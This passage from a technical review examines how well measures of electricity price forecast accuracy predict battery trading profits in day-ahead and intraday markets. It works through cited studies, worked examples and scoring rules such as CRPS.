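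The paper's pair of forecasts with equal error measures shows the same thing. The forecast that earned 24.68 euros has an MPD of 0.91 euros and an MHD of 6.5 hours, while the one that earned 0.16 euros has an MPD of 13.50 euros and an MHD of 1.5 hours. These figures seem to be averages of the two deviations, not their sum, because a sum of whole hours on a single day cannot end in a half. When doubled, the MPD figures differ by 25.18 euros, which is close to the 24.52-euro difference in profits.

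Maciejowska and colleagues note that MPD is closely related to lost profit but doesn't account for energy losses or the extra hours that longer-duration batteries need. It also doesn't account for the order of the hours. In the next example, a lossless one-hour battery starts the day empty and runs one cycle.

| | 3:00 | 8:00 | 13:00 | 20:00 | MPD | Profit (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual price | 30 | 100 | 10 | 90 | | 80 |
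| Forecast F | 30 | 90 | 10 | 95 | 10 | 80 |
| Forecast G | 30 | 100 | 10 | 60 | 0 | 70 |

Forecast F puts the highest price in the wrong hour, but the battery still makes the best trade, buying at 13:00 and selling at 20:00. Forecast G gets the hours of the lowest and highest prices right, but the highest comes before the lowest. Because G underestimates the evening price, the battery buys at 3:00 and sells at 8:00, and earns 10 euros less. Such days had little effect on the ranking in the German data, where the correlation for the one-hour battery was always stronger than −0.90.

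MPD is still useful for comparing forecasts in euros without modelling a battery. But it is weak evidence that a measure of forecast quality can predict value, because it already contains most of the value. Cov-e and Corr-f are better evidence because neither includes the price that the battery misses.

### A second low at midday

The averages hide large changes over the five years. In the windows that began in 2020, the correlation between the MAE and the one-hour battery's profit was around −0.45. By 2021 it had weakened to about −0.06, and in the last two years it moved between −0.24 and 0.12, so at times larger errors went with slightly higher profits.

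The strength of MHD's correlation for the same battery fell from 0.75 to 0.1 within a year, towards the end of 2024. Maciejowska and colleagues attribute this to solar power, which has deepened the midday drop in prices. Many days now have two cheap periods, one at night and one around noon. Suppose the price is lowest at 3:00, at 20 euros, but the forecast low is at 13:00, when the actual price is 21. The error is ten hours under MHD, but the battery's owner loses only about one euro.

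Corr-f was steady until the second half of 2023 and then weakened. By the end of 2024 its correlation with the one-hour battery's profit was only 0.26, while for the three-hour battery it never fell below 0.62. Maciejowska and colleagues don't explain the fall. It may be that Corr-f is calculated from all 24 hours while the one-hour battery uses only two, so forecasts can differ in Corr-f because of hours in which this battery never trades. The last window covers 2024, when the gap between the best and worst forecasts was widest in euros, so Corr-f was least useful for choosing a one-hour battery's forecast in the year when the choice affected profit most.

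### When the forecasts are all alike

All 192 forecasts come from the same data and three related types of model. If their errors are nearly the same size, ranking them by RMSE is likely to show a low correlation with profit even if accuracy matters. Serafin and Nitka (2025) illustrate this with a comparison of seven forecasts in *Data-driven Calibration Sample Selection and Forecast Combination in Electricity Price Forecasting*.

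Seven forecasts cover prices in Germany, Spain and New England from 2021 to 2024. They all use the same linear model but differ in the past days used to fit it and in whether they average several estimates. The battery loses 10% of the energy when charging and 10% when discharging, and each cycle costs 50 euros. It trades only if the forecast price difference after losses is at least 50 euros. Costs and profits for New England are in dollars.

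The forecast with the lowest RMSE did not earn the most in any of the 12 combinations of market and year. In Germany, it earned between 0.3% and 7% less than the most profitable forecast, depending on the year. But the forecast with the highest RMSE earned the least in 8 of the 12 cases, including all four years in Germany. Over those four years, the least accurate German forecast earned 55,331 euros, while the other six earned between 57,284 and 58,282 euros, within 2% of one another. RMSE was enough to identify the clearly worse forecast, but not to rank the others.

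Profit is a noisy measure too, especially when the battery seldom trades. In New England in 2021, the battery traded on only 7 to 16 days, depending on the forecast, so one or two lucky days could change the forecasts' ranking by profit.

### Eight forecasts for Sardinia

Sbaraglia, Fiori Maccioni and Zedda (2024) had already proposed their own measures in *Optimizing Energy Storage Profits*. They simulated a 1 MW, 4 MWh battery with no energy losses in the Sardinian day-ahead market from 2019 to 2023. They calculated the share of perfect-foresight profit lost with each of eight simple forecasts, such as the previous day's prices, averages of the previous weeks and standard time-series models.

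The Sort measure is the share of hours that the forecast misplaces in the day's ranking. An hour one place off counts as much as an hour twenty places off, so almost every forecast looks equally bad. From 2019 to 2022, all the scores were between 0.80 and 0.86.

The Multistep measure, the most elaborate of the three, simulates a simplified battery that buys and sells in one-hour steps, as often as is profitable. The score is the difference between what this battery would earn with the actual prices and what it would earn by following the forecast.

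The published figures for 2019 to 2022 are enough to calculate Spearman's correlation between each measure and the share of profit lost. A useful measure should have a correlation close to 1, because larger errors should go with larger losses.

| Year | RMSE | Multistep |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| 2020 | 0.21 | 0.71 |
| 2021 | 0.07 | 0.57 |
| 2022 | −0.62 | 0.81 |

With only eight forecasts, these correlations are rough. Multistep tracked profits better than the RMSE every year, but it has the same problem as MPD because it is a profit calculation for a slightly different battery.

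The most striking result is from 2022, when the forecast with the highest RMSE (105 euros) lost the smallest share of profit (10.6%). That forecast averaged prices from the same weekday in the previous four weeks. The forecast with the lowest RMSE (74 euros) lost 14.0%, about 9,500 euros more over the year. Gas prices were moving quickly in 2022, so the four-week average was often far from the current price level, but it still had the smooth, typical daily shape that the battery needed. Copying the previous day's prices gave an RMSE of 83 euros and lost the most profit (15.6%), probably because it also copied that day's peculiarities.

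### Five commercial forecasts for Finland

Commercial forecasts may differ more from one another than the versions of a model that a researcher builds. Heikkilä (2026) compared Finnish price forecasts from five anonymous providers in a master's thesis at Aalto University, *Evaluation of Day-Ahead Electricity Price Forecasts for Multi-Market Optimization*. The results below are for October 2025 to January 2026, after the market had moved to 15-minute prices.

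| Provider | MAE | RMSE | Corr-f | MPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14.64 | 24.10 | 0.82 | 22.45 |
| 3 | 17.02 | 25.89 | 0.79 | 24.68 |
| 1 | 18.72 | 29.50 | 0.80 | 27.04 |
| 2 | 19.93 | 30.99 | 0.71 | 33.64 |
| 5 | 24.00 | 34.33 | 0.66 | 38.94 |

The MAE, RMSE and MPD rank all five providers in the same order, and Corr-f only swaps providers 1 and 3. Heikkilä concludes that the classical error measures are not sufficient on their own, but in this period a buyer using only the MAE would have chosen the same provider.

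The measures disagree more on difficult days. Heikkilä separated out the quarter of days with the widest price range, the kind of days that bring in most of the money in arbitrage. In the preceding year of hourly prices, provider 3 had the lowest RMSE on those days (46.62 euros) and provider 4 the third lowest (50.61 euros), but provider 4 had a lower MPD than provider 3 (33.46 euros against 40.40 euros).

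The thesis also shows why Corr-f is hard to interpret as an amount of money. Provider 4's Corr-f was higher on the volatile days than on the others (0.86 against 0.81), but its MPD was more than four times as high (33.46 euros against 7.66). Large price differences make the order of the hours easier to predict, but they also make each mistake more expensive. Corr-f can help compare two forecasts of the same days, but not estimate how much money a forecast will lose from one period to the next.

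The thesis also measures the share of days on which the price in the hour forecast to be most expensive is within a set distance of the day's highest price. With hourly prices, provider 4 came within 10 euros of the highest price on 72% of days and within 10 euros of the lowest on 92%. Hirsch and Ziel found that the most expensive hour in Germany was easier to identify than the cheapest. These results are compatible because several hours often have prices close to the day's lowest, so a forecast can miss the cheapest hour without costing the owner much.

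Heikkilä didn't simulate a battery and concedes that the link between these measures and real trading results is uncertain. The thesis therefore shows that the measures can agree with one another, but not that any of them predicts profit in Finland.

### Deciding whether to trade at all

The batteries in the main German study trade every day, but an owner who counts the cost of ageing also has to decide whether to trade. Tadayon, Detering and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of electricity price forecasting on the optimal day-ahead dispatch*, compared schedules with and without ageing costs, using several forecasting models based on past prices. The battery missed 28.27% of the revenue possible with perfect foresight when its schedule ignored ageing costs, and 84.84% when the schedule included them.

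Part of that increase may come from dividing by a smaller profit, as in Germany in 2020, since ageing costs reduce what a battery can earn. But a forecast can also rank the hours correctly while making the price differences too small, so the battery stays idle on days when it should trade. Such a forecast has perfect Corr-f and MPD scores, which therefore don't reflect the missed profit. The RMSE is at least higher when the forecast curve is too flat.

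The Wrocław group has since tested batteries that can stay idle, this time with probabilistic forecasts. Weron and Maciejowska (2026), in *From electricity prices to profits*, found that the forecasting method that generally scored best on accuracy in Germany and Spain was also the best for trading, particularly when the battery had operating costs.

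## How good a forecast has to be in the intraday market

In the day-ahead auction, a battery owner commits to a schedule before knowing any price, so the owner needs some kind of forecast. In the intraday market, the owner can see the prices at which other traders are willing to buy or sell. The owner can run a battery profitably on those prices alone, so a forecast is worth only the profit it adds.

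### Trading on the prices on offer

Intraday trading in Germany opens at 15:00 on the day before delivery. For each delivery period, traders post offers to buy (bids) and offers to sell (asks), and the exchange matches a new order at once if its price meets an existing one. The list of unmatched offers is called the order book. A delivery period therefore has no single intraday price, as Oeltz and Pfingsten (2025) point out in *Rolling intrinsic for battery valuation in day-ahead and intraday markets*. Exchanges publish averages instead, such as ID3 for trades in the last three hours before delivery and ID1 for trades in the last hour.

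The choice of average price considerably changes a battery's estimated earnings. In *The Value of Battery Energy Storage in the Continuous Intraday Market*, Hornek, Lee and colleagues (2025) calculated that a one-hour, 1 MW battery with perfect foresight would have earned 110,663 euros in 2023 at ID3 prices and 140,238 euros at ID1 prices.

Many owners and researchers use a strategy called rolling intrinsic, which comes from gas storage. It has three steps:

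1. Find the schedule that earns the most at the bids and asks now on offer for all remaining delivery periods.
2. Make those trades immediately, which locks in the profit.
3. When prices change, repeat the calculation from the current position, and switch trades if the gain exceeds the cost.

*Improving Algorithmic Trading for BESS on Intraday Electricity Markets* (Hirsch, Schaurecker and Wozabal, 2026) gives an example with four delivery hours and two rounds of trading. The battery is lossless, holds 1 MWh, has a duration of one hour, and starts and ends empty. Each table cell shows the bid and then the ask, in euros per MWh.

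| Delivery hour | First round | Forecast for the second round | Second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 / 30 | 29 / 31 | 31 / 32 |
| 2 | 25 / 27 | 28 / 30 | 29 / 32 |
| 3 | 58 / 60 | 65 / 67 | 66 / 68 |
| 4 | 63 / 65 | 61 / 63 | 64 / 66 |

In the first round, rolling intrinsic buys hour 2 at 27 and sells hour 4 at 63, for a profit of 36 euros. In the second round, it could buy back hour 4 at 66 and sell hour 3 at 66 instead, which gains nothing. The paper reports a gain of one euro because it uses a buy-back price of 65, although its table gives 66. If the bid for hour 3 had risen to 70, the switch would have added 4 euros.

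The strategy never needs a later trade to make its schedule work, so it takes no price risk. But it ignores the value of waiting for a better price.

A battery can earn more by trading faster, even without a forecast. In *High-frequency intraday trading for battery storages*, Schaurecker, Wozabal and colleagues (2025) replayed the German order book for 2021 and recalculated a battery's schedule about 24 million times. The battery earned 14% more than one whose schedule was recalculated every minute and 58% more than one whose schedule was recalculated every hour.

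Hornek and colleagues added a very simple forecast. Every five minutes, their strategy planned the next eight hours and traded the three nearest quarter-hours still open for trading. It assumed that each period's price would equal the average of its last four trades, or the intraday auction price if delivery was more than five hours away. In 2023 the one-hour battery earned 146,237 euros, 11% less than the 164,400 euros it would have earned with perfect foresight. For a five-hour battery, the shortfall was about 7%.

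In this test, perfect foresight means replacing the forecast with the average price of the trades in the following minute, so the 11% measures only the cost of not knowing prices a minute ahead. An owner who knew how prices would move for the rest of the session could earn more. The test also left out wear costs, although the one-hour battery ran more than seven cycles a day.

### A threshold for tau

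Falezza sets a target for the forecast itself. He simulates a 10 MW, one-hour battery whose schedule is recalculated every 15 minutes using a price forecast for each remaining quarter-hour of the day. Unlike the strategy of Schaurecker and colleagues, the simulation has no order book and uses a single price for each quarter-hour.

To control the quality of the forecasts, Falezza made them artificially:

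forecast = α × actual price + (1 − α) × random noise

A computer search adjusted α until the forecast reached the desired Kendall's tau. In 24,000 simulations, the value capture ratio rose steeply up to a tau of about 0.70 and then levelled off. Above a tau threshold of about 0.85 to 0.95, the battery earned at least 97% of perfect-foresight revenue. Falezza found the same threshold in the energy crisis years of 2022 and 2023 as in calmer years, and concluded that improving accuracy beyond it is not worth paying for.

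However, the threshold depends on how the artificial forecasts are made, as well as on the battery's decision problem. If α is 0.8, two prices that differ by 100 euros differ by only 80 in the forecast, apart from the noise. A battery that expects smaller price differences trades more cautiously, so it loses less when the forecast ranks the prices wrongly. Falezza also tried two methods that keep the full spread of real prices, one of which shuffles the actual prices among the quarter-hours. With these methods, the threshold rose to about 0.95 to 0.99. Falezza reasonably defends the lower threshold because models trained to minimise error also produce forecasts that vary too little.

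The artificial forecasts also rarely swap the day's highest and lowest prices, because random noise mostly reverses the order of periods with similar prices. That swap, which Le Roux-Tardif tested, is the most expensive kind of mistake.

The simulations also cannot show that tau predicts revenue better than the MAE. In this formula, the error in each quarter-hour is (1 − α) times the difference between the noise and the actual price, so raising α improves tau and reduces the MAE at the same time. Separating their effects would require forecasts with the same MAE but different tau, or the same tau but different MAE.

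### Five real forecasts

Falezza then tested five forecasts on German data for 2023 to 2025. One, called persistence, repeats the previous day's prices. The day-ahead forecast uses each hour's auction price for all four of its quarter-hours. The machine-learning model uses past intraday prices, day-ahead prices and weather data. The hybrid uses the machine-learning model for the next eight hours and day-ahead prices after that.

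| Forecast | MAE (euros per MWh) | Tau | Share of perfect-foresight revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect foresight | 0 | 1.000 | 100% |
| Hybrid | 1.30 | 0.948 | 99.7% |
| Day-ahead prices | 2.22 | 0.928 | 99.5% |
| Machine learning | 2.75 | 0.918 | 99.2% |
| Persistence | 30.1 | 0.000 | 32.8% |

MAE and tau both rank the five forecasts in the same order as revenue does, so an owner who chose by MAE would have picked the best available forecast. Falezza acknowledges the matching order below the results, but the abstract still presents tau, "rather than MAE", as the main predictor of revenue. The paper also refers to an "MAE advantage" of persistence, although persistence has by far the largest MAE, about 11 times that of the machine-learning model.

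The results support the narrower claim that accuracy brings diminishing returns. The hybrid's MAE is less than half that of the machine-learning model, but it captures only half a percentage point more revenue. Falezza estimates this gain at less than 9 euros a day for the 10 MW battery.

All three real forecasts in the middle of the table capture more than 99% of the revenue with a tau below the stricter threshold of 0.95, so a forecast can evidently be good enough without reaching it.

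### Two implausible figures

German intraday prices have a regular daily pattern. Average prices in 2024 were highest in the evening and lowest in the early afternoon, with a second peak in the morning (Yu and Bunn, 2026, *OrderFusion+*). Quarter-hourly prices from late 2018 to 2020 also peaked in the morning and evening (Puć and Janczura, 2024, *Corrected Support Vector Regression for intraday point forecasting of prices*). If this pattern persists from one day to the next, yesterday's prices should put far more than half of the pairs in the right order. Persistence should then have a tau well above zero, the value it would have if yesterday's prices gave no information about the order of today's.

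The revenue figure supports the same conclusion. A battery that traded in random hours would earn nothing on average, and would lose money after energy losses and wear. A battery using the persistence forecast earned a third of the maximum, so the forecast must contain some useful information about price order. Tau can be zero even when a forecast gets the cheapest and most expensive hours right, but that is unlikely over three years of data. Even 33% looks low compared with the Sardinian day-ahead market in 2022, where a battery that used the previous day's prices as its forecast captured 84% of perfect-foresight profit.

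The MAE of 2.22 euros for day-ahead prices is also too small. A 1 MW battery can buy or sell at most 1 MWh in each of the year's 8,760 hours. If intraday prices differ from day-ahead prices by an average of 2.22 euros, the most that the battery could gain by trading at intraday prices instead is

2.22 × 8,760 = about 19,400 euros a year

Hornek and colleagues calculated that in 2023 the one-hour battery earned 40,590 euros at hourly day-ahead prices and 109,747 euros at the average quarter-hourly intraday prices. For earnings to differ by 69,157 euros, the two sets of prices must have differed by at least 7.90 euros per MWh on average. Even if they had been identical in 2024 and 2025, the average difference over the three years would be above 2.60 euros per MWh.

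One possible explanation is that Falezza's intraday prices are mostly day-ahead prices. Falezza took both sets from SMARD, but the table of contents of the platform's user manual, the Bundesnetzagentur's *Benutzerhandbuch* (2026), lists one category of wholesale prices and no separate one for intraday prices. In another of Falezza's tests, a battery scheduled using day-ahead prices earned 100.0% of the intraday revenue possible with perfect foresight. That was about 52,000 euros per MW a year, closer to the day-ahead result of Hornek and colleagues than to any of their intraday results, although the years and cost assumptions differ.

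This evidence does not prove that the data are mislabelled. If they are, the three good forecasts had an unfair advantage because all of them use day-ahead prices, and their 99% result is weak evidence about the real intraday market. The simulations with artificial forecasts would be less affected, since they need only a realistic daily price curve.

### Reserve payments and intraday income

The battery's main reserve product in Falezza's study is frequency containment reserve, which helps keep the grid's frequency steady and earned 6.5 times as much per MW as intraday trading. The study concludes that dividing the battery's capacity between markets matters more than forecasting intraday prices.

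The ratio applies to a battery that has already committed much of its capacity to reserve. The rules require it to keep enough energy for half an hour of full reserve delivery, so it sold 5 MW of reserve in each of the 157 weeks. That left enough capacity for only 0.86 intraday cycles a day. Falezza calculates that the ratio would fall to 4.3 at 1.3 cycles and 2.8 at two cycles, and estimates a ratio between 2 and 4 for a battery that traded intraday as well as possible.

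The advantage is much smaller for the battery as a whole. It earned 1,753 euros a day across all markets and 1,432 euros trading only intraday, so the other markets added about 22%. If persistence captured only 33% of the intraday-only revenue, as in the forecast test, using it would cost the owner about 960 euros a day, three times what the other markets add. Allocation across markets therefore matters more than choosing between two good forecasts, but less than choosing a good forecast over a very bad one.

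Allocating the battery across markets also requires forecasts. With perfect foresight in every market, the battery would have earned 2,573 euros a day, 820 euros more than it did. Part of the gap arises because the owner has to bid for reserve without knowing which price the operator will accept. The price level matters for these bids, and a system that adjusted them to market conditions earned 62,547 euros more over three years than a fixed rule.

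### When a forecast competes with a real offer

Hirsch and colleagues used forecasts to decide when to wait. They backtested the rolling intrinsic strategy on the German order book for 2023 and 2024, trading only hourly products. Every hour, their model forecast the range of prices for the rest of the trading session. They took a low quantile of that range as a price at which the battery might still buy, and a high quantile as one at which it might still sell.

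The strategy treats these forecast prices as additional offers. It accepts a real offer immediately if that offer is better than the forecast. If the forecast is better, it posts an order for the battery at the forecast price and waits for somebody to accept it.

In the four-hour example, the forecast bid for hour 3 is 65, which is higher than the 63 on offer for hour 4. The owner therefore buys hour 2 at 27, waits, and sells hour 3 at 66 in the second round. The profit is 39 euros, 3 more than without the forecast.

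Now suppose every forecast price is 5 euros lower. The hours are still ranked correctly, so tau is 1. But the owner expects to buy hour 2 later at 25, below the current price of 27, and to sell hour 3 later for only 60, below the current bid of 63 for hour 4. The owner therefore sells hour 4 at once and waits to buy. By the second round, the asks for hours 1 and 2 have both risen to 32, so the profit is 31 euros, 5 less than with no forecast.

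The price level matters here because the owner compares a forecast with an actual price, so an error that raises or lowers all forecasts equally doesn't cancel out. It would cancel out if the owner compared one forecast with another, as in Falezza's model.

Evidence from Sweden also suggests that such errors are expensive. Ebrahimi, Mohiti Ardakani and colleagues, in *Economic Impact of Forecast Errors on BESS Participation*, simulated an 80 kWh battery in the day-ahead and reserve markets in 2025. A 20% forecast bias reduced profit by about 14.7% relative to perfect foresight, while 20% random variation reduced it by only 1.0%. This is probably because a biased forecast can send capacity to the wrong market, while random errors partly cancel out across the price scenarios. The two 20% figures may not represent errors of the same size, though, so the comparison doesn't show that bias costs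 15 times as much for a given RMSE. The study also doesn't cover continuous intraday trading.

### Longer batteries gain, one-hour batteries lose

Waiting exposes the owner to losses that rolling intrinsic avoids. Hirsch and colleagues therefore gradually withdraw the forecast offers between 120 and 40 minutes before delivery, so that the owner doesn't have to correct a large position at the last moment. A stop-loss rule also switches the forecasts off for the contracts being traded when the plan based on them has a suspiciously higher projected profit than a plan based on real offers alone. Each day, the strategy chooses its quantiles and stop-loss limit based on their profit over a recent 30-day period.

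Forecasts raised profits over rolling intrinsic without forecasts by 1% to 27% for two-hour batteries and by 13% to 42% for four-hour ones, depending on size, but lowered them for one-hour batteries. Hirsch and colleagues suggest that a longer-duration battery spreads its trades over several hours, so one bad forecast does less damage. Larger batteries gained more, probably because the forecasts delayed trades until closer to delivery, when more offers are available and a large order moves the price less.

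The size of these gains is uncertain because the appendix lists much lower profits without forecasts than the percentages imply. By the appendix's figures, even some one-hour batteries would have gained.

The appendix also shows how much a better forecast could be worth. These are the profits of a four-hour, 100 MWh battery over the two years, without the stop-loss rule. Each figure is for the quantiles that turned out best, which an owner could not have known in advance.

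| Forecast | Profit (million euros) |
|---|---|
| Day-ahead price plus typical past deviations | 4.13 |
| Latest intraday price plus typical past deviations | 4.41 |
| Regression with many inputs | 4.58 |
| Regression with few inputs | 4.66 |
| Actual range of prices for the rest of the session | 10.66 |

Trading on the best real forecast earned 44% of what trading on the true price range would have earned, far below the 89% in the study by Hornek and colleagues and the 99% in Falezza's. Perfect foresight is worth much more in this market because it includes knowing the best moments to trade over many hours, so the lower share doesn't necessarily mean the forecasts are worse. An owner therefore can't judge from a value capture ratio whether a forecast is good enough without also knowing what perfect foresight covers.

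### Accurate forecasts and stable forecasts

Hirsch and colleagues found that larger forecast errors were associated with lower daily profits. The relationship was stronger when the battery's trading strategy required more favorable prices, because the strategy then depended more on the forecast.

Less stable forecasts, meaning those with a larger average change between one hourly forecast and the next for the same delivery hour, also went with lower profits. For example, a battery might buy an hour at an ask of 27 euros because the forecast predicts a better selling price later. If the next forecast reverses that prediction and the bid is still 25 euros, selling the hour back loses 2 euros plus fees, without moving any energy.

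A forecast can also be too stable. The forecast based on the day-ahead price hardly changes during the session, but it has large errors because it doesn't use new information. Even a perfect forecast has to change as trading continues, since fewer future prices remain to be predicted. An owner should therefore avoid forecasts that change without good reason, rather than all forecasts that change.

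### Comparing days and comparing models

Errors and profits can be linked here even though the RMSE and MAE were poor guides to profit in the day-ahead study of 192 forecasts. Hirsch and colleagues point out that they compare days, while the day-ahead study compares models. This invented example of two models over three days shows how both results can be true.

| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Average |
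|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X, MAE | 4 | 8 | 20 | 10.7 |
| Model X, profit (euros) | 100 | 80 | 30 | 70 |
| Model Y, MAE | 5 | 9 | 21 | 11.7 |
| Model Y, profit (euros) | 104 | 84 | 34 | 74 |

With either model, the battery earns less on days with larger errors. But it earns more with model Y every day, even though model Y is always less accurate, so a company that chose the model with the lower MAE would earn 4 euros a day less. This correlation across days can help an owner decide when to rely less on a forecast, but not which forecast to buy.

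The range of forecast quality also affects the result. One of Falezza's five forecasts is far worse than the rest and scores badly on any reasonable measure. The three good ones differ in revenue by only half a percentage point. The 192 day-ahead forecasts were probably much more alike than these five. As in Serafin and Nitka's comparison, the MAE and RMSE are useful for rejecting bad forecasts but much less so for choosing among good ones.

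The last difference is that in continuous trading, unlike in an auction, the owner also has to judge whether the offer on the screen is good. Hirsch and colleagues argue that forecasts of averages such as ID1 and ID3 are unsuitable for this. Even if a forecast average of 60 euros is exactly right, the owner still doesn't know whether the price will reach 75 before trading ends.

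## Probabilistic forecasts and profit as a measure of their quality

A probabilistic price forecast gives a probability for every possible price. Researchers can judge it with a score that compares it with the actual prices, or by the profit a battery makes trading on it. In *Probabilistic forecasting with a hybrid Factor-QRA approach*, Maciejowska, Serafin and Uniejewski (2023) call profit "a universal approach applicable to any forecast", whatever error the forecaster set out to minimise. Hirsch and Ziel disagree. They showed that a battery strategy used in several studies can earn more with a false forecast than with the true one.

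### Scores that reward honesty

A proper scoring rule scores probabilistic forecasts so that forecasters cannot expect a better score by reporting something other than what they believe. The absolute difference between the stated probability and the outcome is a plausible score, but it is not proper. Suppose a forecaster believes that the price in some hour has a 30% chance of being negative, and the outcome counts as 1 if the price is negative and 0 otherwise. Stating 30% gives an expected absolute difference of 0.42, but stating 0% gives 0.30, so the forecaster expects a better score by stating 0%. With the squared difference, stating 30% gives 0.21 and stating 0% gives 0.30. No other stated probability gives less than 0.21, and the true belief gives the lowest expected score in the same way for any other belief, so the squared difference is a proper score.

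It is also strictly proper, which means that forecasters get the best expected score only by reporting their true beliefs. A score that gave every forecast the same mark would be proper but useless for comparing forecasts.

The usual score for price forecasts is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which is strictly proper. For a forecast that lists equally likely prices, it is

CRPS = average distance from the listed prices to the actual price − ½ × average distance between two listed prices

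A lower score is better. The first term alone would be lowest for a forecast that listed only the median, so the second term lowers the score as the forecast's spread increases. When the forecast is a single price, the second term is zero and the score equals the absolute error.

In the earlier example, the price will be 40, 50 or 120 euros with equal probability. If the price is 50, a forecast that gives all three prices equal probability has a CRPS of 26.7 − 17.8 = 8.9. Its average CRPS over the three outcomes is 17.8, compared with 26.7 for a forecast of 50 alone.

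The CRPS is also twice the average pinball loss over all quantiles, so it gives every quantile the same weight. A trader may need only two quantiles, and then the forecast with the best CRPS may not be the most useful.

### Limit prices taken from the forecast

The quantile-based trading strategy uses exactly two quantiles a day. Uniejewski and Weron introduced it in 2021 for the Polish market. According to Nitka and Weron (2023), in *Combining predictive distributions of electricity prices*, it earned 5% to 19% more there than trading on single-value forecasts. That version settled failed orders in the balancing market. Uniejewski (2023), in *Smoothing Quantile Regression Averaging*, moved all the trading into the day-ahead auction. His battery has 2 MWh of usable capacity and starts half full, and the owner does the following each day:

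1. Pick the hours with the lowest and the highest median forecast.
2. Choose a prediction interval, a range that should contain the price with a stated probability. For an 80% interval, the buy limit is the 90% quantile of the price in the cheap hour and the sell limit is the 10% quantile in the expensive hour.
3. Place both orders, each for 1 MWh of stored energy. If only one succeeds, the battery ends the day full or empty, and the next day the owner adds an order without a price limit to bring it back to half full.

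Every accepted order trades at the auction price, not at its limit, so a generous limit lets more trades through without making any given trade more expensive.

In tests on German and Spanish prices from mid-2017 to 2023, the strategy raised profit per MWh traded by up to 3.5% compared with placing unlimited orders in hours chosen using a single-value forecast. The largest gain came in Spain with a 94% interval, which blocks very few trades. Uniejewski's forecasting method, which tends to give wider intervals than standard methods, had the lowest average pinball loss in both countries. It was also the most profitable in Spain and among the most profitable in Germany.

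### Does the lowest CRPS earn the most?

Nitka and Weron tested this directly by combining 12 probabilistic forecasts of German prices in groups. They used either equal weights or weights that a program repeatedly adjusted for each percentile to minimise the CRPS. The test covered 554 days from June 2019 to the end of 2020.

One group of six forecasts had the lowest CRPS of all when the program chose the weights. The table compares the group's total profit with those weights and with equal weights. The risk appetite is the width of the prediction interval. Perfect foresight would have earned 13,587 euros.

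| Risk appetite | Quantiles used as limits | Profit with CRPS weights (euros) | Profit with equal weights (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% and 75% | 11,924 | 12,210 |
| 0.6 | 20% and 80% | 12,138 | 12,225 |
| 0.7 | 15% and 85% | 11,995 | 12,115 |
| 0.8 | 10% and 90% | 11,931 | 11,922 |
| 0.9 | 5% and 95% | 10,911 | 10,409 |

The more accurate combination earned less at the three narrower intervals, by at most 2.3%, and 4.8% more at the widest. Nitka and Weron conclude that the extra accuracy doesn't justify the computing effort, which was about 500 times that of equal weights. But the computation took under 20 seconds on a laptop, so the better reason to doubt the value of the extra accuracy is that it didn't reliably increase profit.

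They suspect that the CRPS weights earned less because they were less accurate for the few lowest percentiles, especially early in the pandemic. That can't be the whole explanation, because at a risk appetite of 0.5 to 0.7 the limits come from the 15% quantile or higher. Across all 12 combinations in their table, the groups with better CRPS generally earned more, but CRPS and profit ranked the best combinations differently.

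Nitka and Weron also report that their forecasts reached between 80% and 96% of the maximum profit, but they measure this from the worst possible result, a loss of 21,425 euros, instead of from zero. The ordinary value capture ratios are 48% and 90%. Always buying at hour 3 and selling at hour 19, hours picked with hindsight, would have captured 59%.

### Why an exaggerated forecast can earn more

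Hirsch and Ziel simplified the strategy so that either both orders go through or neither does. The expected profit is then

expected profit = probability that both orders succeed × average profit when they do

A forecaster who overstates the uncertainty raises the buy limit and lowers the sell limit. More trades go through, but the additional ones reduce the average profit per trade. Total profit rises or falls depending on which effect is larger.

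Suppose the expected prices are 50 euros in the cheap hour and 100 in the expensive one. The prices are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10, and the battery has no losses. The buy limit is the 80% quantile and the sell limit the 20% quantile. Each row of the table represents a forecaster who gets the expected prices right but states a different standard deviation. All amounts are in euros.

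| Stated standard deviation | Buy limit | Sell limit | Days with a trade | Average profit per trade | Average profit per day | Average CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 54.2 | 95.8 | 44% | 61.0 | 26.8 | 6.10 |
| 10 (true) | 58.4 | 91.6 | 64% | 57.0 | 36.5 | 5.64 |
| 15 | 62.6 | 87.4 | 80% | 54.0 | 43.4 | 5.92 |
| 20 | 66.8 | 83.2 | 91% | 52.0 | 47.3 | 6.56 |

The forecast with the correct standard deviation has the best CRPS, but the battery's owner earns 19% more with the forecast that overstates the standard deviation by 50%, and even more with the one that doubles it. An owner who ignored the spread and traded every day would earn 50 euros.

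The cause is the trading rule, which the exaggerated forecast partly corrects. With the honest forecast, the owner refuses to buy at 59 euros even though the energy would sell for about 100. A sensible limit would be the price at which the trade stops making money, and the 80% quantile is unrelated to that price.

The incentive to misstate the standard deviation can also disappear. If the expected prices are 90 and 100 euros and the standard deviation is 20, the battery earns 15.4 euros a day with the honest forecast. Overstating the standard deviation by half reduces this to 14.5 euros, because the battery makes too many trades at a loss, and understating it by half reduces it to 14.1. But a proper score must reward honesty whatever the true distribution is, so the first case proves that the strategy's profit is not a proper score.

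Some versions limit the exaggeration by skipping the day if the sell limit is below the buy limit. In the first case, the limits would cross at a stated standard deviation of about 30 euros, so a forecaster could still profitably overstate it by nearly 20 euros.

Electricity prices in different hours also tend to rise and fall together. This makes the price difference more predictable and the trade safer, yet the battery trades less. If both prices turn out 10 euros higher than expected, the trade would still earn 50 euros, but the owner doesn't buy because the price of 60 euros is above the limit of 58.4. The honest forecast leads to a trade on 64% of days if the prices are independent and on 60% if they are perfectly correlated. If both limits were medians, the share would fall from 25% to zero.

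An earlier study, *Ranking probabilistic forecasting models with different loss functions*, fits this criticism well. Serafin and Uniejewski (2024) used nine models to forecast German electricity prices and traded each day on the one that had performed best over the previous 30 days. They tried six measures of performance, four based on the pinball loss and two on coverage, the share of prices that fall within the forecast's range. At almost every interval width, they earned the most per MWh when they chose the model by how often both limit orders would have gone through.

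Widening a forecast is enough to raise that share, so the criterion doesn't separate good forecasts from vague ones, although it suits the strategy. In Uniejewski's version of the strategy, a failed order probably costs more than in the example, because the owner has to make up for it the next day at whatever the price is. Among the criteria based on the pinball loss, the average over all hours and quantiles did best, ahead of those based only on the two quantiles the battery used.

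### One schedule, many forecasts

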